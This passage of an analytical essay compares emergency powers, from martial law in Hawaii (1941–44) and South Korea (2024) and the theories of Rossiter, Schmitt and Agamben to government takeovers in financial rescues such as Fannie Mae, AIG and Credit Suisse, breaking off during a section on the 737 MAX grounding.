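Hawaii was a US territory when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Its governor, Joseph Poindexter, could declare martial law if there was an invasion or imminent danger of one, pending a decision by the president. Lieutenant General Walter Short, the senior army commander, asked him to do so that day. According to a territorial official's diary, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999), Short warned that for all he knew landing parties were on their way. Short said he would lift martial law within a "reasonably short time". Poindexter signed the declaration, and President Franklin Roosevelt approved it two days later. Martial law lasted until 24 October 1944.

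As in early Rome, one official formally declared the emergency and another held the power. But General Short had asked for that power, and he was also the governor's main source of information about the danger. His staff had already prepared for martial law, and his proclamations were on file by March 1941, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin. In a History.com article, Blakemore quotes the legal historians Harry and Jane Scheiber, who were struck by how much better prepared the army was to govern Hawaii than to defend it from air attack.

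Poindexter's proclamation asked the general to exercise all the powers of the governor and the territory's judges, although a governor had no judicial powers to delegate. The arrangement had no end date. It was to last until the danger of invasion had passed, and the army was best placed to judge whether it had.

The army closed the courts the next day and set up its own. In the provost courts, which handled most cases, a single officer could try a civilian without a jury. History News Network's *The Tyrannical History of Military Tribunals for Civilians* reports 22,480 provost trials in Honolulu in 1942 and 1943, 99% of which ended in conviction. One officer heard 819 cases and convicted in all of them. *Relations between military forces and the population of Hawaii* (Roehner, 2014) counts 37,162 trials across the whole territory in 1942 alone. Roehner is a physicist who worked from incomplete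 army papers, so the total is uncertain. He counts 12,124 convictions on the island of Oahu in the second half of 1942, or about one for every 21 residents.

A high conviction rate is weak evidence of injustice if most defendants were charged with offenses they could hardly deny, such as breaking a curfew, and many of the charges were of this kind. But the officers had no legal training, often discouraged or barred lawyers, and knew that no court would hear an appeal, so nobody could tell which convictions were correct and which were mistaken.

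Military police arrested Harry White, a Honolulu stockbroker, on 20 August 1942 for embezzling shares from another civilian, a charge unrelated to the war. A provost court refused his requests for a jury and for more time to prepare, and sentenced him to five years in prison five days after his arrest. Bars had reopened six months earlier. Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter at the navy yard, received a six-month sentence for a fight with two Marine sentries in February 1944, more than two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

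Under martial law in Hawaii, the army could give orders to the judges who tried to check it. In August 1943 a federal judge in Honolulu, Delbert Metzger, fined the commanding general $5,000 for contempt after the army refused to bring two detainees to court. The general forbade judges to accept petitions for habeas corpus, in which a prisoner asks a court to rule on whether his detention is lawful, and military tribunals could punish anyone who disobeyed.

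Washington ended military rule in stages. Few people had protested at first, but *Martial Law in Hawaii* describes growing pressure from prominent residents, including the territory's attorney general, J. Garner Anthony, as the threat of invasion faded. In February 1943 Roosevelt returned some powers to the governor and the courts over the army's objections, but the army kept the right to try civilians for breaking its orders. Duncan faced that charge a year later, and Anthony became his lawyer.

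The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* and White's case together on 25 February 1946, sixteen months after martial law ended, and ruled for both men. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion rested on the statute that let the governor declare martial law. Black wrote that Congress had meant the army to help keep order and defend the islands, and had not authorised it to replace the courts.

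Justice Frank Murphy went further and relied on the Constitution. The army had argued that punishment in wartime must be swift. Murphy answered that a fair trial inherently takes time, and that this could not become "the very reason for taking away those rights". Chief Justice Harlan Stone noted that the army had allowed crowds to gather in bars and places of amusement from early 1942, and he saw no reason to think a jury was more dangerous than those crowds.

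Justice Harold Burton, who dissented with Justice Felix Frankfurter, thought his colleagues were judging wartime commanders with hindsight. He wrote that judicial authority is largely negative and executive authority generally positive, which is close to the difference between constraint and command. He concluded that courts should leave the executive room to act and, within limits, to choose when to hand power back. He also noted that the army had gradually given up control from the first weeks of martial law.

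His argument is persuasive for December 1941, when nobody knew whether the Japanese fleet would return. It is much less persuasive for White's trial, which took place more than two months after the American victory at Midway. The trial court had found that Hawaii's courts could have worked throughout if the army had let them, and an embezzlement case could have waited for a jury without harm.

### South Korea, December 2024

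President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. About half an hour later the army issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Soldiers and police moved to surround the building. Of the Assembly's 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and at about 01:00 they voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it at about 04:30, six hours after it began.

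Yoon both declared the emergency and took the power it gave him. South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate first, but he treated this as a formality. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he called in 11 cabinet members shortly before the broadcast, and several testified that he only told them what he had decided. He left out nine others or told them too late to attend.

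Under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members ask him to, so 151 votes were enough. Yoon could not lawfully respond as Brüning had, because the president cannot dissolve the Assembly.

But the members still had to get into the building. Some, including the Speaker, climbed the perimeter wall, and a crowd of citizens gathered outside. Police let some members through before closing the gates again. Staff piled furniture against the doors to slow soldiers who had broken in through the windows. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the troops had been more determined or had started earlier, the members could have been unable to exercise a clear constitutional right.

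Yoon probably intended martial law to last longer than it did. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had tried to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to CBS News' *Former South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for rebellion*. Yoon maintains that he used his presidential powers lawfully, and he has appealed. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027 and that prosecutors are asking for the death penalty.

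Other judgments are final. On 4 April 2025 all eight justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon from office. They upheld five grounds, listed in Daum's *Fate sealed*, including the unlawful declaration of martial law and the attempt to blockade the Assembly. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating the cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest.

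In a further case, a court sentenced Yoon in June 2026 to 30 years over drone flights into North Korea in October 2024. Prosecutors say he ordered the flights to raise tensions and create grounds for martial law at home. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the rubbish-filled balloons the North had been sending south, and he is appealing. If the conviction stands, it will be an example of a leader with the power to declare an emergency trying to create one.

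### Who declares the emergency and who can end it

| Case | Who declared it | Who held the power | What became of the overseer | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome to 202 BC | A consul, usually at the Senate's request | The dictator | The Senate kept meeting | The dictator, by resigning; otherwise the deadline |
| Rome under Sulla and Caesar | In effect, the man who wanted the power | Sulla, then Caesar | The Senate met but could not refuse | Only the dictator |
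| France, 1793–94 | The Convention | The Committee of Public Safety | The Committee replaced the ministers it supervised | The Convention, in any month |
| Germany, 1930–32 | The president | The president and his chancellor | The president dissolved the Reichstag when it objected | The Reichstag, unless the president dissolved it |
| Hawaii, 1941–44 | The governor, at the army's request | The army commander | The army closed the courts, then partly reopened them | The US president |
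| South Korea, 2024 | The president | The president | The Assembly met despite the blockade | The Assembly |

Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who holds the power is not enough to keep emergency rule short. Hawaii had this separation, yet military rule there lasted nearly three years. France's Committee of Public Safety also got its powers from a separate body, and kept them for over a year. In South Korea, the same person declared martial law and held the power, but martial law was over by morning.

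Having someone other than the person who gains power declare the emergency seems to help mainly with false alarms. Roman consuls, who lost power by naming a dictator, had to be pushed into it. Sulla and Yoon stood to gain from the emergencies they declared, and neither faced an outside threat that required one. The danger to Hawaii in December 1941 was real, so a more sceptical governor would probably have signed the proclamation of martial law too. The separation did little to restore civilian rule there, because the proclamation left Governor Poindexter no say in when military rule would end.

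Whether power was returned depended more on whether someone else had the authority to end the emergency and was in a position to use it. Early Rome had a fixed deadline, and South Korea had an assembly that the president could not dissolve. The Reichstag had the right to end emergency decrees, but Hindenburg could dissolve it. The Convention could have voted the Committee out in any month, but for a long time its members were too frightened. Roosevelt could have restored civilian rule at any time, but he was thousands of miles away, had a war to run and relied on the army for advice.

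These six arrangements come from five countries or territories, and were chosen because they differ and historians know a lot about them. Historians rarely write books about an emergency that a governor declares before a flood and lifts on time, so famous cases probably make emergency powers look more dangerous than they usually are. The comparison can show that a safeguard failed at least once and how, but not how often such safeguards fail.

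The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter reached a similar view about how an emergency should begin and end. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he argued that democracies sometimes need a temporary concentration of power, and he proposed eleven criteria for keeping it safe. The people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends. The government should use it only if necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, and should arrange its end in advance. Those who hold it should follow legal requirements, do no more than the crisis demands, make no permanent changes, represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and answer for what they do. The power should last no longer than the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to the way it was governed before.

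Early Rome meets most of Rossiter's criteria. Weimar Germany's Article 48 fails the criterion on who may declare an emergency, and martial law in Hawaii fails those on planning its end and doing no more than the crisis demands. But Rossiter drew his criteria from a study that included Rome, Weimar Germany and the United States, so they should be expected to fit these cases. South Korea is a fairer test. Yoon's declaration of martial law violated the criteria on necessity, legality and who may declare an emergency. Article 77 of the constitution met the criterion on who may end one, and the National Assembly used it to make Yoon lift martial law.

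France shows a limit of Rossiter's criteria. In April 1793, a separate body appointed the Committee of Public Safety, whose mandate expired every month. The Committee had to report weekly and did not control the treasury. These rules largely satisfied Rossiter's criteria, which describe a good arrangement but cannot ensure that the people who have to enforce it will stay safe and willing to say no.

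### Whether law can govern an emergency

Schmitt doubted that any law could anticipate an emergency, so he would have rejected Rossiter's approach. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever "decides on the exception".

Weimar Germany fits this best. President Hindenburg decided that a budget dispute endangered public order, and when the Reichstag disagreed, he dissolved it. Schmitt himself took the national government's side in 1932, representing it in court after Chancellor Papen used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state.

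South Korea fits Schmitt's theory much less well. Yoon decided that there was an emergency, but the Assembly overruled him within three hours. A follower of Schmitt could reply that the Assembly, or perhaps the hesitant soldiers, turned out to be sovereign. But if the sovereign is whoever prevails, nobody can use the theory to tell who is sovereign until the crisis is over. In Hawaii, no one person decided, because the governor, the general and the president each needed one of the others to act.

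The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepts much of Schmitt's description but rejects his attempt to give the exception a place within the law. In *State of Exception* (2003) he argues that the exception creates a space without law, where officials use the force of law without a law that authorizes it. His Roman model is the *iustitium*, a suspension of ordinary legal business in a crisis, rather than the dictatorship. He also argues that emergency rule is becoming a normal way to govern, and that plans like Rossiter's are dangerous because measures meant to save democracy can destroy it.

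In Hawaii, the army issued orders about a wide range of daily life and enforced them in its own courts. As Black pointed out in *Duncan*, one authority wrote the orders, interpreted them and punished people who broke them. White was sentenced five days after his arrest. Agamben would say that this was force with the outward form of law, and that Hawaii therefore fits the idea of a space without law despite its orders and courts.

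His warning that emergency rule can become normal fits Germany in 1931 and 1932, but not South Korea, where martial law ended through ordinary constitutional procedures, or Hawaii, where civilian courts recovered all their powers. His larger claim is about a trend across modern states, which a few famous cases cannot establish. Establishing it would require a count of ordinary emergencies, including the many that ended on time.

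## Financial rescues in which supervisors became managers

Bank failures come close to providing such a count. Nearly 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013. In most cases, a public agency took command on a Friday evening, and another bank reopened the branches under its own name within days. Few people outside the affected towns remember these failures. But in September 2008 officials took control of an insurance group, which they held for about four years, and two mortgage companies, which they still hold.

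### Lenders of last resort, conservators and receivers

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, so even a healthy bank would run out of cash if all its depositors wanted their money on the same day. A lender of last resort, normally a central bank, lends to such a firm when nobody else will. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic advice in *Lombard Street* (1873): lend freely, at a high rate of interest, against good security. A central bank that follows this advice does not need to manage the borrower, because it can sell the security if the loan is not repaid.

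A loan does not help much if losses have used up the firm's capital. A public agency may then put the firm into conservatorship, where the agency runs it to restore it to health, or into receivership, where the agency takes it over to sell or close it. In the United States, failed banks usually go into receivership.

Bagehot's lender only sets terms, while a conservator or receiver runs the firm. In a crisis, a public body can move from the first role to the second within days, even without any ambition to take control. The supervisor often knows more about the firm than any outsider because its examiners have been reading the books. A public body may also be the only one able to provide what the firm needs in time, whether money or a legal protection such as a guarantee or an exemption from a shareholder vote. And anyone who puts public money at risk has good reason to attach conditions,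 including a say in who spends it.

The firm's right to refuse does little to limit those conditions. Suppose its owners would keep B if it went bankrupt, the firm would be worth V with the loan, and the lender wants a share s of it. The owners do better by accepting whenever

(1 − s)V > B

If bankruptcy would leave them with nothing, B is zero and they should accept any s below 100%. A competing lender would keep s down, but would need time to inspect the books. So a board's decision to sign overnight is good evidence that it had no better offer, but little evidence that the lender needed everything it asked for.

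### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them for investors and guarantee the payments. About 70% of American home loans depend on them, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Congress created both companies, but in 2008 they had private shareholders and their own boards.

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act became law on 30 July 2008, when the housing crash was already causing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac heavy losses. It created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The Act also let the FHFA appoint itself conservator or receiver if either company became critically short of capital, as a federal appeals court explained in *Thomas Saxton v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*. On 6 September, less than six weeks after the Act became law, the FHFA made itself conservator of both companies and replaced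 their chief executives.

The Act made resistance unlikely, and both boards consented to the appointment of a conservator. A company could ask a court to remove the conservator, but its directors would have had to decide to sue, and the Act, as published by GovInfo, protects directors from liability to shareholders if they consent in good faith.

The FHFA then held all the powers of Fannie's and Freddie's directors, officers and shareholders, so it was running the companies whose capital rules it set. Unlike Carige's shareholders, the companies' shareholders could not vote on new capital. When some of them sued, the D.C. Circuit (2017) rejected several of their claims because the right to bring those claims had passed to the agency. The Act also forbids courts from restraining or affecting the conservator's use of its powers, and the Seventh Circuit, in *Roberts v. Federal Housing Finance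 Agency* (2018), read this as a bar on any judicial interference.

The Treasury supplied over $187 billion in rescue money and received preferred stock that paid 10% a year, according to a summary in LexPlug's *Collins v. Yellen*. The companies owed almost $19 billion a year in dividends and often had to draw on Treasury money to pay them. In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the formula so that the companies would hand over their entire net worth each quarter, apart from a small reserve. Officials presented the change as a way to end this circular borrowing. Shareholders objected that the companies were returning to profit and that the government would take all of it. The companies went on to pay about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than they would have paid under the old formula, as Howe (2021) reports in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief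 for shareholders of mortgage giants*.

The change may have been sensible, but nobody with a separate interest negotiated it for the companies. Their conservator and their main investor were both part of the US government.

The shareholders' main challenge reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Collins v. Yellen*, decided in June 2021. The justices agreed unanimously that the FHFA had stayed within its powers as conservator, as Nielson (2021) explains. A conservator normally has to look after the company. The Act also let the agency pursue its own best interests, and Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that these included the interests of the public it served. An agency with such a wide mandate would find it hard to exceed its powers.

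The shareholders did win a constitutional point, though it gained them little. The Act had protected the FHFA's director from dismissal without cause, and a majority held that this violated the separation of powers. President Joe Biden replaced the director the same day. A lawsuit meant to limit the government's control of the companies had brought their conservator under the president's direct control. Some contract claims also survived in the lower courts, and in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million, about half of 1% of the extra $124 billion.

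The Treasury has since let the companies keep their profits to rebuild their capital, but the conservatorships continue. Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director since March 2025, dismissed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both. According to KIOS, the economist Simon Johnson, one of those dismissed, considers the chairmanships legally dubious because federal law bars the director from holding any position at either company. The FHFA says Pulte has the authority. In June 2026 President Donald Trump also made him acting director of national intelligence. Analysts quoted in *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) doubted that he would have time to end the conservatorships. Trump said a share sale was still possible but "not a rush", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*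 (2026). The privatization plan had collapsed by mid-November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026).

### AIG

State regulators oversaw the insurance companies of the American International Group (AIG), and a small federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw the group as a whole. When AIG ran short of cash, the Federal Reserve, which did not supervise it, took charge because it had the money. The group's supervisors had little part in the decision, so AIG is more a case of overseers being displaced than of overseers taking over.

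AIG had sold guarantees on other firms' investments, many of which depended on American mortgages. As those investments lost value, AIG's customers demanded cash. On Friday 12 September 2008 AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the figure passed $75 billion, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017). On Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, which made private money even harder to find. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered AIG an $85 billion loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed the Federal Reserve to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances" to borrowers who could not get adequate credit from banks.

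The terms went well beyond a high rate and good security. AIG would pay 12% interest, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley were paying about 3.5% or less, as the Court of Federal Claims noted in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015). The government would receive 79.9% of AIG's equity and keep it even after AIG repaid the loan. The chief executive, Robert Willumstad, had to leave. AIG's board accepted the same day, with one director dissenting. Edward Liddy, the government's choice, took over two days later, and staff from the New York Fed and its advisers moved in to oversee the business. The common shareholders had no vote on the deal, but one director later testified that they would at least keep 20% of the company (s = 0.799), where a bankruptcy would have wiped them out (B = 0).

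Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government. After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to charge interest but not to take shares. He wrote that a Federal Reserve Bank "has no right to control and run a company" it has lent to. He quoted an email, written the day after the rescue, in which one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers described the government as "on thin ice and they know it". But he awarded the shareholders nothing, because their stock would have been worthless without the loan.

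The Federal Reserve (2015) responded that it had acted legally and that tough terms had protected taxpayers. In 2017 the Federal Circuit vacated Wheeler's ruling without deciding whether he was right about the law. It held that any claim over the equity belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to take the case on 26 March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. Nearly ten years after the rescue, there was still no binding judgment on whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully demand most of a company in return for a loan.

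Wheeler thought that AIG's harsher treatment had no legitimate purpose. But the size of the loan, the largest ever made under section 13(3), is a fair reason for the government to have taken shares, because taxpayers who carry that much risk have a reasonable claim to some of the gain. The case for taking over management is weaker, because a public body can own shares without running the business. The government put its shares in a trust, but only after it had chosen the chief executive. AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government sold the last of the shares in December 2012, at a total gain of at least $17.6 billion.

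### The European Central Bank's letters to Ireland and Italy

In 2010, Irish banks were surviving partly on emergency liquidity assistance, which is lending by a national central bank outside the ECB's normal operations. The ECB did not yet supervise banks, but its Governing Council could stop this lending by a two-thirds vote if the lending interfered with the tasks of the euro area's central banks. In *Irish letters*, the ECB puts all central-bank support for Irish banks at about €140 billion by November 2010, or around 85% of Ireland's GDP.

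On Friday 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan. The Governing Council had approved more lending the day before, but Trichet (2010) wrote that it would approve further lending only if the government made four commitments in writing. Ireland had to ask the other euro-area governments for financial support; promise budget cuts, economic reforms and a restructuring of its banks, all in agreement with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB; provide the banks with the capital they needed, partly out of its own cash reserves; and guarantee repayment of the emergency loans. Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week. Ireland applied for a rescue that Sunday.

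Legally, the Governing Council had only what Montesquieu called the power of rejecting. But by threatening to use that veto, the ECB chose a national policy. There was only one way to obey its instruction to send a request, and a government whose banks would fail without the money could not easily refuse.

It is less clear how much difference the letter made. The ECB argues that the government needed to ask for help in any case because markets had already lost confidence in Ireland. It also argues that ECB rules allowed lending only to solvent banks with adequate collateral. Irish officials were already discussing a rescue with European and IMF staff that week. Whelan (2015), in a paper for the European Parliament, finds that the ECB played a key role in the timing and conditions of rescue programmes, but that the circumstances in Ireland remain unclear. The ECB kept the letter secret until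 November 2014, publishing it after the European Ombudsman had asked the bank to reconsider.

The ECB had leverage over Italy because it might buy Italian government bonds, in which investors were losing confidence. On 5 August 2011, Trichet and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi. In the letter (ECB, 2011), which soon reached the Italian press, they called for large-scale privatisation of local services, looser rules on hiring and dismissal, stricter pension rules and a balanced budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned. They even encouraged him to use performance indicators in schools and courts.

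Trichet and Draghi also told Berlusconi that they wanted the main measures enacted by decree-law and ratified by parliament before the end of September. Decree-laws are themselves an emergency power, which the Italian constitution allows a government to use in cases of necessity and urgency. They lapse unless parliament converts them into law within 60 days.

The letter did not mention bond purchases, but the ECB began buying Italian bonds within days, as BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reports. When Romano asked Trichet whether the two were linked, Trichet replied that there had been no negotiation (*Interview with Il Sole 24 Ore*, 2011). This may be literally true, since Berlusconi could work out for himself that the ECB was able to support his government's bonds. Trichet also said in the interview that monitoring individual countries' economic policies was a job for the finance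 ministers and the Commission, not the ECB, which is hard to reconcile with a letter about Italian pension rules.

The ECB's influence over Italy weakened once it had started buying Italian government bonds. Berlusconi's government issued an austerity decree on 13 August, but by the end of the month it had agreed to drop some of the measures. The ECB could have stopped buying in response, but that would have risked restarting the panic it was trying to end.

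### Credit Suisse

On 15 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, and the Swiss central bank announced that Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they and the government announced the bank's sale to UBS, the largest. Between the two announcements, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, issued an emergency ordinance on liquidity support, which it amended on the day of the sale, according to AWP's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). The council relied on two articles of the constitution that let it issue temporary ordinances against serious threats without waiting for parliament.

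The amended ordinance let the two banks merge without the shareholder votes that Swiss law normally requires. UBS paid about CHF 3 billion in its own shares. The state agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses and provided a liquidity backstop of up to CHF 100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16 billion and were designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Bondholders usually rank ahead of shareholders when a company fails, but Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that the AT1 bondholders got nothing even though shareholders were paid.

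FINMA carried out part of this plan, but it did not run the bank. The government, working with FINMA and the central bank, decided the largest question, whether Credit Suisse would survive, and left UBS to manage the result.

About 3,600 investors challenged the write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in a lead case that the write-off had lacked a legal basis and revoked FINMA's order, according to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the day of the write-off, so the judges found that the bond contracts' condition for a write-off had not been met. They also held that the emergency ordinance could not supply the missing authority. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court,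 which suspended the ruling's effect. The bonds remain worthless for now, and the appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

After the rescue, the finance ministry cancelled unpaid bonuses for Credit Suisse's executive board and cut those of the next two levels of management by 50% and 25%. A lower court overturned the cuts in March 2025, but in October 2026 the Supreme Court published a judgment restoring them. The ministry had relied on Article 10a of the Banking Act, which parliament had passed years earlier for banks that need state aid, whereas FINMA's write-off of the bonds depended in part on a provision that the government wrote on the same day. If the appeal over the bonds fails, only the bonus cuts will stand.

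Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion in public liquidity support by the end of March 2023. The lenders recovered all of it long before the courts had finished.

### How the FDIC takes over a bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000 and acts as receiver for banks that fail. Usually the state or federal agency that licensed the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC. Under a 1991 law, once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, its regulator normally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to justify another course.

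The FDIC often starts work weeks before a bank closes. Its staff value the bank's loans and invite other banks to bid in confidence. Officials then close the bank, usually on a Friday, and the FDIC transfers the deposits and many of the loans to the winning bidder. The FDIC must generally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, so it has little discretion over what the bank becomes. Selling the leftover assets and settling lawsuits can take years, but nobody has to run the failed bank during that time.

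If a bank fails too suddenly for an auction, the FDIC can operate a temporary bridge bank. It did this after California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, and it agreed to sell most of the business 16 days later. A bridge bank's charter lasts two years and can be extended by one year up to three times. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender that failed in July 2008, spent eight months under FDIC management.

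The FDIC's legal powers are about as broad as the FHFA's. It also takes over the rights of directors and shareholders, and an almost identical clause stops courts from interfering, so its shorter stay in control must have other causes. With most failed banks, a separate authority declares the failure, the FDIC has had time to prepare, and thousands of other banks are potential buyers. The FHFA appointed itself six weeks after it was created, and no company could have bought Fannie Mae. The FDIC's record is good evidence that command can be brief when a buyer exists, but much weaker evidence about firms too large for anyone to buy. However, JPMorgan Chase did buy Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets, on the day it failed in September 2008.

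### The Dodd-Frank Act and the 2020 lending programmes

Congress responded to the AIG rescue in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Federal Reserve may now use section 13(3) only for programmes with broad eligibility, so it cannot lend to a single failing company as it did to AIG. It needs the Treasury secretary's prior approval and may not lend to insolvent borrowers. A 2015 Federal Reserve rule requires at least five firms to be eligible for any programme. The Federal Circuit noted that Congress has also required the Federal Reserve to report on such lending, including what it receives in exchange.

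Dodd-Frank offers a receivership modelled on the FDIC's for any future failure like AIG's. For an insurance group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, must approve. For most other financial companies, two-thirds of the FDIC's board must approve instead of the director. The Treasury secretary then decides in consultation with the president. If the company is put into receivership, the FDIC must liquidate it and remove the managers responsible for its condition. No one has used this procedure.

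The requirement of broad eligibility helps prevent a lender from taking command of its borrowers, though Congress may not have had this in mind. A lender dealing with thousands of companies has to publish standard terms and cannot choose each one's chief executive, as it could with a single company. The Federal Reserve did not run any of the borrowers when it lent widely in the spring of 2020, after the pandemic froze credit markets. With the Treasury's approval, it set up programmes to lend to businesses and cities and to buy corporate bonds. Congress had provided $454 billion to back some of these programmes.

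The Treasury and the Federal Reserve disagreed publicly over closing the programmes. On 19 November 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, announced that those backed by the new money would end on 31 December. He asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused funds and extended four other programmes for 90 days. The Federal Reserve said it would have preferred to keep them all, but complied. In December Congress took back $429 billion and barred the Federal Reserve from reopening several of the programmes on the same terms without congressional consent. The last of the extended programmes closed in July 2021, and by the end of that summer the Federal Reserve had sold its corporate bonds.

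Mnuchin's critics thought he had acted too soon, since infections were rising, and that he was limiting what the incoming Biden administration could do. Credit markets stayed calm, though nobody could be sure in November that they would. The Treasury could end the programmes because each had an expiry date and could be extended only if both the Treasury and the Federal Reserve agreed.

### Setting the limits in advance

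In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that unelected officials can legitimately hold great power only if legislators have set its purpose and limits beforehand. In a crisis, those officials can act faster than any parliament, so politicians are tempted to leave them the hardest decisions, including who will bear the losses. Tucker wants the law to establish what a central bank may do in an emergency, and how elected politicians will decide what to do if the bank reaches the limits of its authority. He would forbid lending to fundamentally insolvent firms, because it probably means spending public money that only a legislature should spend. He compares central banks to armies, which fight wars but should not decide when the country is at war.

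The men who ran the American response in 2008 worry more about officials having too little power than too much. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who then led the Federal Reserve, the New York Fed and the Treasury, argue in *Firefighting* (2019) that Congress has since taken away tools that worked, and that no one can know which tools the next crisis will require. Eric Posner argues in *Last Resort* (2018) that officials exceeded their legal powers in some of the rescues, but that the law should give a lender of last resort broader powers.

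They are right that nobody can write a complete list. In 2010 few people would have predicted that a pandemic would lead the Federal Reserve to buy corporate bonds. But Dodd-Frank mostly limits the form of emergency lending and leaves open which markets it may support, so the Federal Reserve could improvise in 2020 without breaking the law. American law also has a procedure for exceeding a limit. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities wanted to protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. They could do so only if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's recommended it and the Treasury secretary agreed after consulting the president. They completed these steps in a weekend.

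Credit Suisse is a harder case for Tucker, because the list already covered the crisis. FINMA had prepared a resolution plan for the bank under rules written after 2008 for this kind of failure. The Swiss authorities feared that using the plan for the first time on such a large international bank would spread the panic, so they chose an improvised merger instead. Even when legislators provide a lawful option in advance, a frightened government may prefer another.

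Tucker's proposal also requires politicians who can give a binding answer at short notice. On the evening of the AIG rescue, Bernanke and Paulson went to the Capitol to tell the leaders of Congress about the loan. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, told them not to treat the meeting as formal approval, though no law required such approval. In Switzerland, a delegation of six members of parliament can approve urgent spending on behalf of the rest. It approved CHF 109 billion for the Credit Suisse rescue on the weekend of the merger. The lower house voted against the commitments about three weeks later, when they were already binding.

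## Emergency orders that stopped an activity without running it

In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned flights of the Boeing 737 MAX three days after a crash. It lifted the ban 20 months later without having run an airline or redesigned the aircraft. The FAA could use a halt because an airliner can stay on the ground for as long as a repair takes, whereas the Swiss authorities could not close Credit Suisse for a few months when its customers would need their money on Monday morning. Stock exchanges, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of the Interior have also used emergency halts, with mixed results.

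### The 737 MAX and the 787

A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, according to Business Jet Traveler, but it only changed the instructions for pilots, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the European regulator followed a day later. More than 40 countries had banned it before the FAA acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts that the FAA's acting head said he had no basis for a grounding, and that President Trump called for one a day later. The FAA then issued the order, citing new evidence from the wreckage and satellite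 tracking that the two crashes might share a cause. By then, Boeing itself had recommended a grounding. Because so little resistance remained, the MAX is an easy test of whether a regulator can stop an activity without going on to run it.

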